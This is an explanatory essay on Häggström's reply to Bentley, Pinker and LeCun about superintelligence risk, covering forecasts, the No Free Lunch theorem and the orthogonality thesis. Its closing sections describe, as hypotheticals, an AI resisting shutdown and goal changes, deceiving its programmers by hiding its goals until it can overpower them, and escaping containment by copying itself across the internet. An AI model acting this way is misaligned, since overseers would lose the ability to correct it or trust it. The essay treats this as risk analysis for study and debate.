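# Häggström's "Remarks on Artificial Intelligence and Rational Optimism": a reply to dismissals of AI risk

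## The 2017 European Parliament debate and the volume that followed

"Remarks on Artificial Intelligence and Rational Optimism" is a short essay by the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. The European Parliament published it in March 2018, in a volume with three other papers. Five months earlier, Häggström had sat on a panel at the Parliament with the computer scientist Peter Bentley and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who both said the danger did not deserve serious attention. Much of the essay is a reply to them.

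Häggström is a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and the author of *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book on science, technology and the future of humanity. His concern about AI has grown since the debate. In a lecture in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) ranked the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent question humanity faces, ahead of climate change.

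A few terms recur throughout the dispute. *Superintelligence* is a machine that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by a machine with human-level or better ability that is flexible enough for all the domains humans normally handle. Häggström's examples of such domains include chess, basketball, software development, cooking and dinner conversation, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid spiral in which an AI improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. It is one way a machine of roughly human ability might quickly become a superintelligence. *AI alignment* is the work of giving AI systems goals that fit human values.

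### The workshop and the volume

The debate took place in Brussels on 19 October 2017, at a workshop of the Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA). María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the Parliament's liberal group, requested and chaired the event. According to the announcement on Epthinktank (2017), the blog of the Parliament's research service, Pinker would address the question "Should we fear the future?" and the panelists would discuss a narrower one, whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI.

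Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, opened with a lecture on human progress. According to the Parliament's own report of the day, *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), he argued that life is improving by several long-run measures of wellbeing, and that this gives good reason for optimism about the future in general. Four panellists then discussed AI: Häggström, Bentley (University College London), the policy researcher Miles Brundage (then at Oxford) and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (University of Mainz).

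All four panellists turned their positions into papers, but Pinker did not contribute one. Häggström listed his essay as finished and accepted in a blog post of 22 December 2017, *Three papers on AI futurology*. The European Parliament published the volume, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, on 26 March 2018. Philip Boucher, the official in charge of it, gave the authors a free hand and wrote a neutral introduction, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted. In his view, any single rational position on AI would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear".

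Giménez Barbat was less neutral. In her foreword to the volume's official Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), she warns lawmakers against legislating for problems that do not exist. She follows Bentley, against another contributor, in calling the idea of AI as an existential threat a myth, and she attributes such fears partly to an inherited human tendency towards pessimism.

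Pinker wrote an endorsement for the volume's back cover. *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018) quotes the English text, which praises a "superb collection, from real experts". One of those experts criticises Pinker by name over several pages. Pinker probably had not changed his mind, though, since the same endorsement describes many of the hopes and fears about AI as "barely grounded in reality".

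The essay is a partisan source for what Pinker and Bentley said at the event. Häggström based it on his preparation and on a blog post he wrote four days after the event, *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (Häggström, 2017). In the post, which is franker than the essay, he admits to some annoyance with Pinker and to not having enjoyed Bentley's presence at all. However, the essay gives the clock time in the public video for the main remarks it disputes, so readers can check them.

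### Two kinds of optimism

Häggström begins with the word "optimism" because the organisers had used it prominently when presenting the event. He at first took "rational optimism" for a contradiction in terms, because he regarded "both optimism and pessimism as biased distortions of the evidence at hand". Häggström (2024) repeats this phrase from the essay in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*. In this sense, an optimist is someone whose expectations are more favourable than the evidence supports. A person who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of a good outcome is not automatically an optimist, since the evidence might justify the figure. Häggström calls it irrational to declare, on insufficient evidence, that everything will turn out well.

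On reflection he accepted a second kind of optimism as rational. It consists of a well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties, an acceptance that the future is still open, and a decision to act on the working assumption that what we do today can improve the chances of a good outcome. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

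He concedes that the working assumption could be false, because the world may be so chaotic that nobody can tell whether a given action raises or lowers the odds of a long and flourishing future. But we do not know that it is, so it makes sense to assume provisionally that our actions matter. Someone who tries to choose well loses little beyond the effort if they turn out not to matter, while someone who never tries may lose a great deal if they do.

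This is a minimal kind of optimism that includes no forecast. Someone who thought disaster more likely than not could hold it, provided the evidence supported that estimate and some action might still help. For the rest of the essay, Häggström therefore only has to show that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to justify working out how to prevent it, not that it is probable.

In his chapter *Scaling Up Humanity*, Brundage (2018) defends a different position, which he calls conditional optimism. He argues that AI could be enormously good for humanity if humanity first overcomes the technical, ethical and political difficulties. His conditions are demanding. Developers must learn to make AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, without causing harm while the systems learn or resisting human control. Societies must also avoid an undue concentration of wealth and power, and avoid development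 races in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. Brundage then supposes all of this solved and asks how good the result could be. He says that he is examining the potential benefits more closely, not making a prediction.

He gives three reasons for expecting a great deal:

- AI would speed up tasks. Software that performs a task well can run in many copies at once, as machine translation already serves millions of people simultaneously. If the same came to hold for science and engineering, Brundage sees no clear limits except those of physics.
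- AI would improve coordination. Many conflicts persist because each party would gain from a joint agreement but has a reason to cheat on it. Automated monitoring could make cheating easier to detect, in arms control for example, and encryption could let the software analyse data that no human ever sees.
- AI could support a leisure society, in which people keep a high standard of living without having to work. As a reasonable minimum, Brundage suggests that life there could be at least as good as any human life has ever been.

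The second reason is the most double-edged. Brundage acknowledges that governments have abused surveillance before, and that automated surveillance and coercion could also sustain an authoritarian state of unprecedented stability, even a global one. Whether these tools lead to arms control or tyranny depends on the political conditions he assumes are in place.

Häggström and Brundage disagree about little here. Brundage describes how much AI could offer, while Häggström discusses the attitude with which to pursue those benefits. Häggström also expects them to be large. He cites a 2013 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI and robotics would add 50 trillion dollars of economic value worldwide over ten years, and he suspects that the figure is too low. (The foreword, at least in Spanish, gives his figure as 30 billion, apparently by mistake.) He too can imagine a good society without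 work, where people give their time to art, love or video games, but he worries about the transition to it. Self-driving vehicles might eliminate the jobs of millions of drivers within perhaps twenty years, and machines are taking over intellectual as well as manual work, so the transition could bring unprecedented inequality and unrest.

Metzinger spoke of rational risk management rather than optimism or pessimism. His chapter proposes a global charter for AI, with a European charter as the first step. He argues that safety standards work only if they bind every country that invests in the research. Otherwise research moves to wherever the rules are laxest, much as companies move profits to avoid tax. He considers this problem among the least likely to be solved, because current incentives all work against a solution.

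Wolff (2018), in *Whither Artificial Intelligence?*, a collection from Goethe University Frankfurt, reprints Metzinger's fifteen recommendations in English. One is that the European Union should ban research that aims to create artificial consciousness, or risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer. Metzinger adds in his longer chapter that copying such systems could multiply the suffering very quickly. Another recommendation is to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons within the Union and seek similar international agreements.

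### The exchange on autonomous weapons

Häggström takes his example of irrational optimism from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He quotes a 2015 open letter that he had signed along with thousands of other scientists. According to the letter, a global arms race is practically inevitable if any major military power pushes ahead with such weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce materials, so they would become cheap and common. They would eventually reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

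Pinker was not worried. According to Häggström, he said that only a madman would build something as horrible as a swarm of robots that uses face recognition to attack individual people. He added that madmen no longer have the opportunity to do such things, because large teams, not lone geniuses, now do the engineering.

The argument works only if large teams will decline to build terrible weapons. Häggström points out that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons in the 1940s, was a very large collaboration, and that similar efforts have produced weapons of mass destruction for more than seventy years. He asks why this should suddenly stop. Pinker also leaves out how arms races work. Even if nobody involved is mad, each side has a reason to build a weapon that it would prefer nobody to have, since the other side may get it first.

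Häggström's argument is the stronger one here. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that teamwork screens out such projects, and the Manhattan Project is one. It does not prove that any state will build swarms of this kind, and Pinker could still make the narrower claim that a lone terrorist could not engineer one. That may be true, but according to the letter, the terrorist would only need to find someone willing to sell one.

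Häggström returned to the episode in *Framtida AI utan AGI* (2021), a chapter of a Swedish book published by Fri Tanke, and added a point about scale that he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An army with 100,000 Kalashnikovs needs 100,000 soldiers to fire them, but it can multiply its autonomous weapons without a matching increase in troops. In a footnote, Häggström explains that Pinker's choice of image was not a response to a short film in which insect-like drones kill eleven students in a lecture hall. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter, released the film in the autumn of 2017, some weeks after the workshop.

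Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that United Nations talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

### The main question in two parts

Häggström considers unemployment and autonomous weapons the down-to-earth risks. The rest of the essay concerns a third risk, a superintelligent AI whose values do not match ours, which he admits is more exotic and more speculative but perhaps no less real. To judge whether it is real, he asks two questions. The first is whether AI development will eventually produce superintelligence and, if so, when and how fast. The second is what a superintelligence would be inclined to do, and whether that could be dangerous.

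The risk is real only if the answer to both questions is yes. This favours the sceptic, who needs to show only that one answer is no. Häggström needs to show that yes is a plausible answer to each, but he does not have to prove it.

At the workshop, Bentley argued that superintelligence will never emerge, and Pinker argued that it need not be dangerous. Häggström remarks that the two seemed delighted to find themselves on the same side, although their reasons were very different. Either objection, if correct, would be enough to remove the cause for alarm, so refuting one leaves the other intact. In his chapter, Bentley also says in passing that nothing suggests a superintelligence would want to harm us, which brings him a little closer to Pinker, but his main argument is still that superintelligence will never emerge.

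## Can superintelligence be built? Bentley's denial and Häggström's answer

At the workshop, Bentley said of superintelligence, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge." Häggström (2018) quotes the remark in *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, his review of the volume. Bentley gives his reasons in his own chapter, where he writes as a computer scientist who builds AI systems and complains that the public debate seldom includes such people. He describes real AI as hundreds of specialised programs that read number plates or detect bank fraud. He compares these programs to gears and springs, and argues that a broken gear may stop its machine but cannot turn into a killer robot.

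### Bentley's three laws

Bentley sums up decades of research in three "laws". The first is that intelligence grows only in response to challenge. He draws on artificial-life research, in which programs evolve in simulated environments. Intelligence develops there only if the challenges are varied and unpredictable and an agent's future depends on meeting them. Most organisms manage without a brain because nothing in their lives requires one. A number-plate reader that could rewrite its own code would never become cleverer, because reading number plates does not require it. Bentley concludes that AI will become only as intelligent as people force it to be, so it cannot run out of control.

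His second law is that intelligence needs the right structure. A trillion simulated neurons are useless unless they are organised correctly, and vision, movement and memory each need a different organisation. Nobody has the mathematics to predict what a new structure will be able to do, so engineers must work by trial and error, adding each structure without disrupting the earlier ones. Bentley wrote in 2018 that no AI used a single method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan investments.

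The third law is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing. Any small change to a design may destroy abilities it already had, so engineers must test each new version on everything it is supposed to do. Bentley expects testing time to grow exponentially in the worst case, which would cancel the benefit of faster computers.

Together the laws make a reasonable case against a sudden intelligence explosion, because each gain would require people to supply a new challenge, a new structure and a new round of tests. But Bentley's claim that superintelligence will never emerge requires progress to stop below the human level, and the laws imply only that progress would be slow and laborious.

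The law about challenge is especially weak support for that claim, because thousands of researchers are paid to set their systems harder problems. Programs can also generate harder problems for themselves. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Bentley supports his law about structure with the No Free Lunch theorem. He takes it to show that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems, and infers that the most effective intelligence needs a new algorithm for each new problem.

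David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search problems in 1997. Häggström's *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) states it as follows. Let V be a finite set of places to look and S a finite set of values. A function f assigns one value to each place, so there are |S|^|V| possible functions. A search algorithm checks the value at one place at a time, never repeating a place, and uses everything it has found so far to choose the next. The theorem applies to any event that depends only on the first k values found, such as finding a value above some target. The probability of such an event, averaged over all |S|^|V| functions with equal weight, is the same for every algorithm, including blind search.

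To see why, suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each contain either a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who wants to find a 1 may open two boxes. Opening A and then B succeeds in six of the eight arrangements, and so does opening A and then C. No other plan does better, because opening one box gives no information about the others. Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where the order in which the player turns over the cards makes no difference.

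Now suppose that the contents of the boxes change at most once along the row. This rules out 0-1-0 and 1-0-1 and leaves six arrangements. Opening A and then B now succeeds in four of the six, while opening A and then C succeeds in five. Even this very weak regularity makes one method better than another.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when all functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling a function's values among the places always produces a function in the set. The six arrangements fail this test, since they include 0-0-1 but not 0-1-0. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to pass it either.

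Häggström had written his paper to rebut William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design who used the theorem to argue that natural selection could not have produced complex organisms. He published a version in *Biology and Philosophy* (Häggström, 2007). Dembski's argument works only if an organism's fitness is unrelated to the fitness of organisms with almost the same DNA. If that were so, changing one letter of a person's genome would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome at random. In fact, most such mutations make no detectable difference. Similar causes tend to have similar effects, and both evolution and learning exploit this.

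Häggström's review calls the No Free Lunch theorem "an utter triviality" and does not discuss its lesson for AI. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing the world is not uniformly random does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well only if its built-in assumptions fit the problems it is given. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the same point to general intelligence and holds that no learner is general without some assumption about the tasks it will face.

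This is correct, but it does not support Bentley's denial. A superintelligence would only have to outperform humans on the problems in our world, and humans rely on assumptions too. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that intelligence only needs to suit worlds with regularities.

Whether one learner can cover many of those problems is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested it with neural networks designed for images. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and trained the networks on them. The networks learned patterns that carried over to new data, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues explain this by the simplicity of real datasets,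 which are far more compressible than random ones. Neural networks favor simple patterns, so they argue that a single flexible learner can serve many fields.

Later attempts to prove AGI impossible have run into the same difficulty. A 2024 paper claimed to show that no feasible learning procedure could produce AGI. According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the proof fails because it allows human behaviour to follow an arbitrary distribution, when only the actual distribution matters.

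### How much testing is enough?

To illustrate how much testing an AI can need, Bentley describes one that sorts objects by their features. If it recognises only ten colours, it can distinguish at most ten kinds of object. A second feature with ten values raises the number to 100, and 100 such features raise it to 10^100. Bentley asks how anyone can know that an AI driving a car will correctly classify every kind of object as "road" or "obstacle".

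Häggström replies in his review that every engineering project relies on partial testing. He invites Bentley to calculate how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to check to test it fully. This is a good reply, because Word exists and works despite its bugs.

Bentley's example of successful testing also counts against him. He writes that evolution produced biological brains by testing countless trillions of them in every possible scenario over billions of years. But the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so evolution cannot have tested 10^100 cases. It produced the human brain by partial testing, and the brain copes with new situations because they resemble old ones.

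The argument is much better as a point about safety. Nobody should let an AI drive a car without extensive tests, and Bentley reasonably asks for certification and for retesting whenever a system learns something new. However, a system can be highly capable before anyone has shown it to be reliable, so the need for testing is not a reason to think advanced AI will never exist. It is a reason to worry, because if exhaustive testing is impossible, developers under commercial pressure may release powerful systems they have only partly tested.

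Bentley also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can check every program for correct behaviour. Without trials, a self-modifying AI could therefore never be certain that a change worked in all cases. Human programmers improve software despite the same limit.

Häggström's review makes two further convincing points. The first is that people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its future. Häggström notes that farmers do not usually claim special authority on the future of agriculture. AI researchers were in any case divided, and prominent ones such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan took the risk seriously. The second point is that Bentley calls people terrible at predicting the future and then makes a confident prediction himself. Häggström also accuses him of ignoring the theory of AI motivation, because Bentley says nothing suggests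 a superintelligence would wish us harm.

The review is less fair about Bentley's motives. Häggström suggests that Bentley is simply offended on behalf of hard-working colleagues. Even if true, this has no bearing on the three laws. Bentley does not appear to have published a reply.

### The argument from the brain

Häggström argues that superintelligence is possible, assuming that the mind is a product of physical processes, with no divine spark. It would be surprising if evolution had produced in the human brain the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence, so better arrangements probably exist. A computer could in principle simulate one of them, so some possible program would be superintelligent.

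The argument leaves open how hard it would be to find that program. Häggström lists several approaches, including deep learning, programs that evolve by mutation and selection, hand-coded reasoning, and copying the brain in detail, and accepts that all of them may fail.

According to Häggström, Bentley made only one argument at the workshop. Bentley said that each new algorithm solves one problem, improves quickly at first and then reaches diminishing returns, and that the next problem then needs another algorithm. Häggström again answers with the human brain, whose "software" he calls a known exception. Bentley could reply that the brain is itself a collection of specialised structures, as his chapter emphasises. But those structures let people learn algebra and chess, and evolution cannot have designed them for either.

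The step from brain to computer is more open to challenge. Häggström supports it with the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what a person could calculate by following mechanical rules. Simulating a brain requires the stronger claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that this is an unproven conjecture about physics. They agree that the mind is physical, but argue that a computer can only run a model of the brain, and that nobody can obtain an adequate one. Such a model would have to specify the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the environment that constantly affects them.

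Landgrebe and Smith make a related objection to machine learning, based on "non-ergodic" processes, in which the average over one long history differs from the average over all possible histories. In an example they borrow from economics, each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent. They hold that human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so success on past data can never guarantee future success.

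Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first developed this case shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Häggström's argument needs only that AGI be logically possible. Evolution produced the brain without having a model of it. People also act in a non-ergodic world without any guarantee of success, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's objection does make it less likely that anyone will build an AI by copying a brain particle by particle, but developers have other options.

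### LeCun's car without brakes

Yann LeCun of New York University, another AI developer and a pioneer of deep learning, joined the dispute in December 2017 when he linked on Facebook to Häggström's blog post about the workshop. He compared warnings about AI to a mid-19th-century prediction that cars would destroy humanity because "we have no idea how to build brakes and safety belts". He added that human-level AI would arrive gradually, and that even if its principles turned out to be few and simple, putting them into practice would take decades.

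LeCun had used the image before, more light-heartedly. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes an earlier post in which LeCun likened a robot takeover to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. LeCun thought a takeover would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once.

Häggström (2017) answered in a Swedish post, *Litet efterspel till panelen i Bryssel*. He wrote that cars do not copy themselves or design better cars, but many researchers expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to copy itself and design better AI. He added that if nobody had invented brakes, people would have stopped buying cars and humanity would have survived. He also accused LeCun of contradicting himself by saying that nobody knows the basic principles of human-level AI and then stating how long it will take to build.

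The first reply is better. LeCun's comparison assumes that engineers can add safety features as problems appear, which works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from. To make the comparison relevant, he would have needed to argue that AI cannot improve itself rapidly. The charge of contradiction goes a little too far, because ignorance of the basic principles is some reason to expect a long wait, though not to be sure of one.

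### Forecasts in 2018 and 2026

Häggström wanted people to admit that they did not know when superintelligence would come. He cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Their median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, and the median respondent gave even odds that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Individual answers ranged across the century and beyond. Bentley cited a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, whose respondents estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years.

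Bentley recalled that Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, had predicted in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Bentley expected the new forecasts to be just as inaccurate. Häggström, by contrast, concluded that superintelligence might arrive within decades or centuries, or never, and warned against assuming that an uncertain date must be a distant one. Shannon's failed prediction supports Häggström as much as Bentley, because if expert forecasts are unreliable, superintelligence could arrive earlier than the median forecast as well as later.

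Forecasts in 2026 still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) said 2047. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

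These figures concern different milestones, so seeing 2050 repeatedly does not show that expert opinion has stayed the same. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI Futures Project had the later evidence, but it is a small group already known for predicting rapid progress. Häggström's wide range of dates is still defensible, though the early dates now deserve much more weight than they seemed to in 2018.

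### One system, many problems

Recent results count against Bentley's claim that each problem needs its own algorithm. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a faster method for the decades-old problem of finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), gave the same model control of a simulated humanoid, and it succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude, another general-purpose model.

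A large network may contain many specialised structures, as Bentley could still argue, but training creates them, so engineers do not have to design each one by hand. This removes much of the delay that his second law depends on.

Landgrebe and Smith doubt this kind of evidence because test questions and answers often leak into training data, and they have good examples. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve in a well-known programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. These findings are a sound reason to distrust scores on old public tests, but leaked answers cannot explain how an AI solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

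Performance is still uneven, and a simulated robot that fails in 39 of 100 episodes is not ready to wash dishes. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, Häggström (2021) warned against taking too much comfort from such failures. He argued that people tend to use "common sense" for whatever humans still do better, so there will be examples of machines lacking it until AGI arrives. He added that an AI might not need every human ability to become dangerous, and that skill at AI research might matter more than the ability to track a football.

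### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence on that skill is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview the following month, reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but the later remark may reflect newer work.

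Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

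Bentley's view that progress takes hard human work is therefore still partly right. People continue to set the problems and correct the results, and no lab has reported runaway self-improvement. But his case against superintelligence requires this dependence on people to last indefinitely, and Anthropic's figures, if even roughly right, suggest that it is already shrinking.

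## Would superintelligence be dangerous? Pinker's dismissal and Häggström's reply

Pinker thinks that even if engineers built a superintelligence, it would have no reason to harm people unless someone gave it one, and that no sensible engineer would. Häggström replies that a dangerous motive can arise without anyone intending it, and that giving a machine safe goals is much harder than Pinker supposes.

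### Pinker's case

Pinker made the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress, and adapted the passage on AI for a February 2018 article in Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of a robot takeover to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles. He attributes the fear to two mistakes.

One mistake, Pinker argues, is to confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal comes from elsewhere. In his view, humans combine reasoning with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive. An AI designed by engineers need not have that desire. It could be as selfless as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

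The other mistake Pinker sees is treating intelligence as a magic potion that solves any problem if there is enough of it. He regards it as a collection of devices, each suited to one kind of problem, and he thinks knowledge comes only from testing explanations against the world. A self-improving AI would also need new chips, and Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on the energy, imported materials and time that chip factories require. His advice about an evil computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one."

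Pinker then considers accidents, in which an AI pursues a harmless-sounding goal with terrible results. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He calls such stories self-refuting. He argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control of the world without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a simple request. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker means.

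Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, attacked the book in Salon in January 2019. Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker wrote that no one would ever give a machine the single goal of making paperclips, since even his food processor has a safety guard. He accused those who warn about AI of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

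Pinker has not changed his mind about the extreme scenarios. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one about paperclips. In November, Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and disputed Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's phrase for such figures, "moods with decimal points". According to Robbins, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

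Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputes Pinker's view of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the correct theory of intelligence, and that later models will be more intelligent still. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making elementary errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, but they did stop. Alexander is right about capability, but a far more capable machine might still have no goals that threaten us, so Pinker's point about motivation needs a separate answer.

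### Final goals and the paperclip maximiser

Häggström answers with a theory he calls the Omohundro–Bostrom framework, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the Spanish text of the essay, *Observaciones sobre la inteligencia artificial y el optimismo racional*, he says that the theory is open to revision, unlike a mathematical theorem, but plausible enough to take seriously.

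Häggström begins by assuming that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Humans would then be in a position similar to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends more on human decisions than on their own. Researchers have considered keeping an AI "in a box", able to affect the world only through a narrow channel that people supervise, but Häggström expects this to work for a short time at best. Once the AI could move freely around the internet and copy itself, the outcome would depend on its goals.

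The framework distinguishes *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with its final goals. For example, a stamp collector may want money only to buy stamps.

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Häggström allows for contrived exceptions, such as the goal of remaining less intelligent than an average dog, but otherwise holds that an AI of any intelligence could have any goal its programmers chose.

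Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from 2003, illustrates the thesis. An advanced AI runs a paperclip factory with instructions to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers keep improving it, and one day, more or less by accident, it undergoes an intelligence explosion. It still has its old goal, so it turns the whole planet, people included, into paperclips, and then starts on the rest of the universe. Häggström says that the example is deliberately cartoonish and that, as far as he knows, nobody fears a literal paperclip catastrophe. The example is meant to show that a catastrophe does not require a mad scientist or ill will.

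Newcomers often object that a superintelligence could not have a goal as stupid as maximising paperclips. Häggström replies that this confuses intelligence with goals. Intelligence is the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever it is, and this one seems stupid to us only because it conflicts with what we want.

Pinker should accept this, since he defines intelligence in almost the same way. But the definition weakens his claim that the accident stories refute themselves. He is right that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be unlikely to misread a simple request. The remaining danger is that a superintelligence could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, since it can understand a goal without sharing it.

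### The instrumental convergence thesis

Orthogonality alone does not make AI dangerous, because a machine that could have any goal might have a harmless one. The second part of the framework, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is the claim that agents with very different final goals will adopt some of the same instrumental goals. Häggström lists five:

- survival, which includes not letting anyone switch it off
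- acquiring hardware and other resources
- improving its own software and hardware
- preserving its final goal
- if its final goal conflicts with human values, keeping a low profile by hiding its goal or its abilities until it can easily overcome human resistance

Whatever its goal, an AI can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Extra resources and better software usually help too. Häggström expects the drive for self-improvement to start the upward spiral once an AI is good enough at designing AI. Whether the spiral would be fast enough to count as an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

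Goal preservation is less obvious. One might expect a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser to notice how narrow its goal is and choose a better one. Häggström imagines it considering a switch to protecting ecosystems. Suppose it predicts the following results (the numbers are invented):

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
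| Switch to protecting ecosystems | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The AI has not switched goals yet, so it still judges both options by the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal would yield 1,000,000 paperclips and switching would yield 1,000, so it keeps its goal. The 500,000 hectares would matter to its choice only if it already had the goal it is considering.

The AI makes no mistake in this calculation, so greater intelligence would not change the result. The same calculation applies if programmers propose the change, which gives the AI a reason to stop them. It may also have a reason to deceive them. If revealing its goal would get it switched off after 100 paperclips, but pretending for years to care about forests would let it make 950,000 of a possible million, it does better to pretend.

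Häggström concludes that people must give an AI good goals before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it probably will not let them change its goals. This resistance to change would also protect a good goal. An AI that truly wanted to preserve ecosystems would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser.

### "Don't build such stupid systems"

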